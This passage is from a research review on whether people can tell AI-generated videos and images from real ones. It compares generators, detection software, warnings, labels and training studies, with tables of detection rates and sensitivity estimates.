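Shykula and colleagues used three generators to make clips from either a written description of a real recording or its first frame. Viewers recognised 45% of LTX 2.3's clips made from text as AI-generated, but only 25% of those made from a frame. For Wan 2.2, the figures were 52% and 34%. For HunyuanVideo 1.5, there was no clear difference (43% and 46%).

A generator that starts from a real frame already has the face, room and lighting, and a person talking for five seconds doesn't move much. The generator has little to invent, and errors have little time to build up. A generator that starts from text has to invent everything, including details such as skin and fabric.

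If this explanation is right, the advantage should shrink when a lot has to happen after the first frame. That would fit the results for crisis scenes, in which water, smoke and crowds have to keep moving. Reviewers recognised about two-thirds of Wan 2.2's clips of these scenes. Liang and colleagues also found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged generated clips with a lot of motion 6.5 percentage points more often than relatively still ones, although people may respond differently.

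Viewers in Sarfraz and colleagues' study found image-to-video clips much easier to spot than text-to-video clips, but the two kinds came from different generators. DF26 is better evidence on this point because it compares both kinds from the same generator, though only in videos of people talking.

Liang and colleagues also compared the two methods, but tested only detection software. On average, AI models trained to detect generated video caught 70.5% of text-to-video clips, 42.7% of clips made from a real first frame and 28.3% of clips made from real first and last frames. The differences run in the same direction as in DF26, but software and people rely on different cues. Viewers could hardly tell the LTX 2.3 clips from real ones, yet those clips were among the easier ones for several detection programs.

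Fakes that keep even more of the real recording may be harder still to detect. Brison, Daiboo and colleagues (2025) tested videos that were only partly altered, for example by removing an object or swapping a face. Their paper, *FakeParts*, reports that people's accuracy was 30% lower on these than on entirely fake videos, but elsewhere gives the drop as over 40%. Because the edits include face swaps, an older kind of fake, this is another reason not to assume that the newest kind is always the hardest to detect.

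### Still images

The fall over time looks clearer for still images. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults identified about 71% of images from early versions of Midjourney but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. As with video, how close 54% is to guessing depends on the false-alarm rate.

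Accuracy on video could follow the same trend, but the image results can't show that it has. Unlike a still image, a video has to move convincingly and often sound right too. The image-to-video clips in DF26 began with a real picture, yet viewers still judged 46% of those from HunyuanVideo 1.5 to be fake, nearly twice the rate for real clips.

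## Do training, feedback and warnings help?

Training, feedback and warnings may improve people's sensitivity (d′), or may only make them more inclined to say "fake". A label on a particular clip is meant instead to stop the clip from influencing people who now know it is fake.

There is little evidence so far that training or feedback makes people better at detecting fake video in new clips. Labels weaken a fake's influence, but many viewers who believe the label still rely on what they saw.

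### Warned and unwarned viewers

Lewis and colleagues randomly divided about 1,080 people in the UK into three groups and showed each person five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only real clips. Another saw four of the same clips and a deepfake, without any warning. The third group also saw the deepfake, but first read a warning that at least one clip was fake.

Without a warning, 32.9% of people who saw the deepfake reported something unusual, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only real clips. The margin of error is about seven points, so the deepfake may have alerted a few viewers in a hundred, but not many more.

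Among the warned viewers, 21.6% flagged only the deepfake. Random guessing would have produced 11%, because 45% of viewers flagged more than one clip and so could not be counted as right, while the other 55% would each have had a 20% chance of picking the deepfake. The 21.6% would be close to chance only if everyone had picked a single clip.

Of the viewers who picked a single clip, 39.3% chose the deepfake, about twice the share expected from guessing. If they picked whichever clip seemed most suspicious, their d′ was about 0.7, close to the average for Xue and colleagues' viewers.

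The warned viewers therefore had some ability to spot the deepfake, but the experiment can't show whether the warning helped, because the unwarned viewers answered a different question. The warning may have made people more sceptical of all the clips, as Lewis and colleagues suggest, but the words "at least one" also invited people to choose several.

Among people who saw only real clips, about 41% of those who already knew about deepfakes reported something odd, compared with 27% of the others. This is clearer evidence of general suspicion than of better detection, since knowing about deepfakes did not make people significantly better at noticing a deepfake when they were shown one.

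General warnings seem to have a similar effect. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made two versions of a one-minute clip in which an invented local official admits to taking a bribe. One was real footage of an actor, and the other was a deepfake made by swapping in another actor's face. Some viewers first read a reminder that deepfake videos exist.

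The reminder did not significantly change how fake either version seemed to people, but it made them less sure that Carter was guilty. On a scale from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), the average guilt rating fell from 2.14 to 0.73 for the deepfake and from 2.18 to 1.49 for the real clip. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against such reminders because they also weaken genuine evidence.

### When viewers know that a clip is fake

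Other viewers in the same experiment read that this particular video had been flagged as a deepfake. The table shows how many people in each group thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason. The table also includes a later experiment, whose video shows a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat.

| Story | Clip | No warning | General reminder | Specific label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
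| Bribe | Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe | Real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Vegan | Deepfake | 87.5% | – | 56.0% |
| Vegan | Real | 83.3% | – | 78.9% |

Each group had 34 to 60 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the label clearly reduced the deepfakes' influence without removing it. In a control group that watched the bribe clip with noise over the confession, only 10.4% thought Carter guilty because of the video.

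A labelled deepfake can influence even people who believe the label. In an earlier experiment with the bribe clip, 52 of the 75 people who saw the labelled deepfake agreed that it was fake. Of those 52, 54% still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty, compared with 12% of a control group.

However, the stories were invented, so people may have answered as they would about a film character, who can be guilty within the story even though the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they can't rule out this kind of explanation.

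*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. In the video, a deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A specific warning lowered viewers' ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings stayed above those of people who saw no video.

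In the second experiment, an introduction described the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Even together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the clip's effect. Clark and Lewandowsky also worked on this study. Its story was invented too, so it doesn't settle the question about fiction. Viewers had to stay on the warning for at least five seconds, so a small label in a social media feed would probably have less effect.

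A false label can also discredit a real video. In the bribe experiment, labelling the real clip a deepfake reduced the share of viewers who found Carter guilty because of the clip from 89.7% to 65.8%. A guilty official could benefit from the same doubt by claiming that a genuine recording is fake. The false label had little effect on the vegan story, though, so the risk probably varies by clip.

### Telling viewers the answers

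*Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do better after learning the right answers. The 110 participants judged 40 clips with sound from the FakeAVCeleb collection and learned after each one whether it was real, then judged the same clips again in a new order. Afterwards they did the same with 40 clips from the Facebook collection that Korshunov and Marcel had used.

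| Collection | Round | Accuracy | Fakes recognised | Real clips called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | First | 63.3% | 51.1% | 24.5% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| FakeAVCeleb | Second | 68.0% | 61.2% | 25.2% | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Facebook | First | 59.5% | 46.6% | 27.6% | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Facebook | Second | 68.2% | 61.4% | 25.1% | 0.96 | 0.19 |

Hashmi and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c, but a rough estimate from the average rates suggests that viewers were better at telling these real and fake clips apart the second time and leaned less toward answering "real". False alarms did not change significantly.

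This doesn't mean that they had learned to spot deepfakes, because they may simply have remembered some of the answers. Remembering about five of the 40 FakeAVCeleb clips, and judging the rest no better than before, would produce the whole gain in accuracy. For the Facebook clips, eight or nine would be enough. (Memory of the real clips should also have reduced false alarms a little. Viewers may have remembered the fakes better, or become more suspicious as well.)

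Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that memory could explain the gain. They had no control group that judged the clips twice without feedback, and they did not test people on new clips after the second round. Everyone judged the Facebook set after finishing FakeAVCeleb, so the start of the Facebook set is the closest thing to such a test. Accuracy there was 59.5%, lower than the 63.3% at the start of the study. The Facebook clips may have been harder, but there is no sign that any skill carried over to them.

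Even after learning the answers, viewers repeated 56% of their first-round errors on FakeAVCeleb and 49% of those on the Facebook clips when they judged the same clips again.

### Training people on video

Combined results look more encouraging. In *As good as chance*, accuracy averaged 65.1% across 15 results from experiments with some form of help, compared with 55.5% in the main analysis of all media. The first figure has a wide confidence interval (55.2% to 74.5%). For still pictures of faces, Stockner and colleagues found an average accuracy of 62.2% in experiments that aimed to improve detection, compared with 56.1% overall.

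The experiments also used different fakes and different viewers, so these differences don't measure how much people gain from training. The 65.1% figure combines results from viewers who received feedback, viewers who had advice from AI, and viewers who watched fakes whose flaws software had exaggerated. *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2023) describes the last method. AI advice and exaggerated flaws may be useful, but gains from them don't show that people can learn to judge an ordinary clip by themselves.

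The review by Somoray and colleagues, which covers research up to December 2023, found that attempts to improve detection had mixed results. None of the experiments retested people later, and six had no control group or control condition.

Two of the reviewers, Somoray and Miller, had run their own training experiment, reported in *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes* (2023). They recruited 454 people, mostly through social media, and gave a randomly chosen half of them ten written tips from the MIT Media Lab, such as checking whether the skin on the cheeks and forehead looked too smooth or too wrinkled. Everyone then judged ten real clips and ten deepfakes, each ten seconds long, knowing that half were fake.

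People given the tips were right 61% of the time, and people without them 60%. The published statistics are consistent with anything from a loss of about one percentage point to a gain of about four, so the tips might have helped slightly, but a large benefit is unlikely. Neither group leaned significantly toward answering "real" or "fake", which suggests that the tips did not make people much more suspicious of real clips. The tips did not make people more confident either.

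The experiment tested a weak form of training, because participants read the tips once and did not practise using them. A course with examples and practice might work better. Some people also posted advice in the comments under the recruitment advertisements, where members of the control group could have read it.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the main problem. Somoray and Miller cite an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which paying people for right answers did not improve accuracy, and neither did telling them about the harm deepfakes cause.

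### Better results with still images

Researchers have compared training methods more thoroughly on still images. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of five short lessons, and analysed results from 1,112. The first lesson gave written tips on common errors, such as extra fingers, unreadable text and impossible shadows. The second added a visual example of each error. The third was a game in which people clicked on the errors. In the fourth, people judged ten images and learned the answers. The fifth explained how image generators work.

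All the groups then judged new images, and 764 people judged another set two weeks later.

| Lesson | Fakes recognised | Real images recognised | Balanced accuracy | d′ | Fakes recognised after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 72.7% | 1.28 | 63.5% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 75.9% | 1.44 | 68.1% |
| Tips with examples | 74.3% | 80.0% | 77.2% | 1.49 | 68.4% |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 73.5% | 1.30 | 61.5% |
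| Feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 72.1% | 1.26 | 63.6% |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 74.2% | 1.37 | 64.0% |

Only the two sets of tips significantly improved how well people detected fakes. The examples raised the hit rate by 13 points but balanced accuracy by only 4.5, because people also called more real images fake. Compared with the written tips, the examples hardly improved d′ and mainly made people more inclined to say "fake".

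Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but the statistical tests were inconclusive. For the visual lesson, the interval runs from a gain of about one point on real images to a loss of about nine.

The feedback group did no better on new images than people who had no lesson. That is another reason to doubt that the gains in Hashmi and colleagues' video study would carry over to new clips, though ten images is very little practice.

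After two weeks, none of the other groups was significantly better than the control group, but this doesn't prove that the training had worn off. The people with written tips still recognised 68.1% of the fakes, almost the same as before. Their lead shrank mostly because the control group did slightly better. Fewer people also took the second test, which made any difference harder to detect.

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested longer training, with short videos and practice questions with explained answers. Each of 524 people judged faces from one of five image generators before and after training. Some learned about flaws across all five generators, while others learned only about the generator they were tested on.

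Specific training worked better than general training for the newest generators when people judged one image at a time. Accuracy on GPT-5's images and the matching real photographs rose from 82.0% to 93.9% with specific training, but only from 75.1% to 75.7% with general training. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, general training lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 81.2% because people labeled more real photographs as fake.

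Five months later, 342 participants took the test again, and accuracy had not fallen significantly in any group. Most of the evidence comes from the same images they had judged right after training. Results on new images were similar, though Guo and colleagues did not test them formally. Each group had only about 34 people, so the study could have missed a loss of several points. It also had no untrained group, so it isn't clear how much of the original gain came from the training and how much from practice with the test.

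The two image studies also measured lasting effects differently. Geissler and colleagues compared trained people with untrained people, while Guo and colleagues compared people with their own earlier scores. By Guo and colleagues' measure, the effect of Geissler and colleagues' written tips also lasted at least two weeks.

### Why tips may not carry over

Different generators make different mistakes. Guo and colleagues examined 100 faces from each of five generators. Among the faces with glasses, more than half of those from the three older generators had mismatched left and right sides, but none from Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5 did. More than half of the faces from these two newer generators looked too perfect, a flaw the researchers did not find in the older ones. Learning to check glasses would therefore not have helped someone identify the newer faces as fake.

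Training for a specific generator avoids this problem only if people know which generator to expect. They usually don't when they come across a clip online, and the training may be out of date once the generator's next version is released.

People can zoom in on a still image and count the fingers, but an error in a video may last only a fraction of a second. If a generator starts from a real frame, the skin, hands and lettering in that frame are genuine, so tips about still images may not help until something moves. Tips for spotting face swaps, such as checking the cheeks and beard, don't help with generated clips that show no faces.

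Lessons about errors in movement and sound might work better than the tips Somoray and Miller tested. But *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* points out that training often teaches people what to look for before researchers have established which strategies help.
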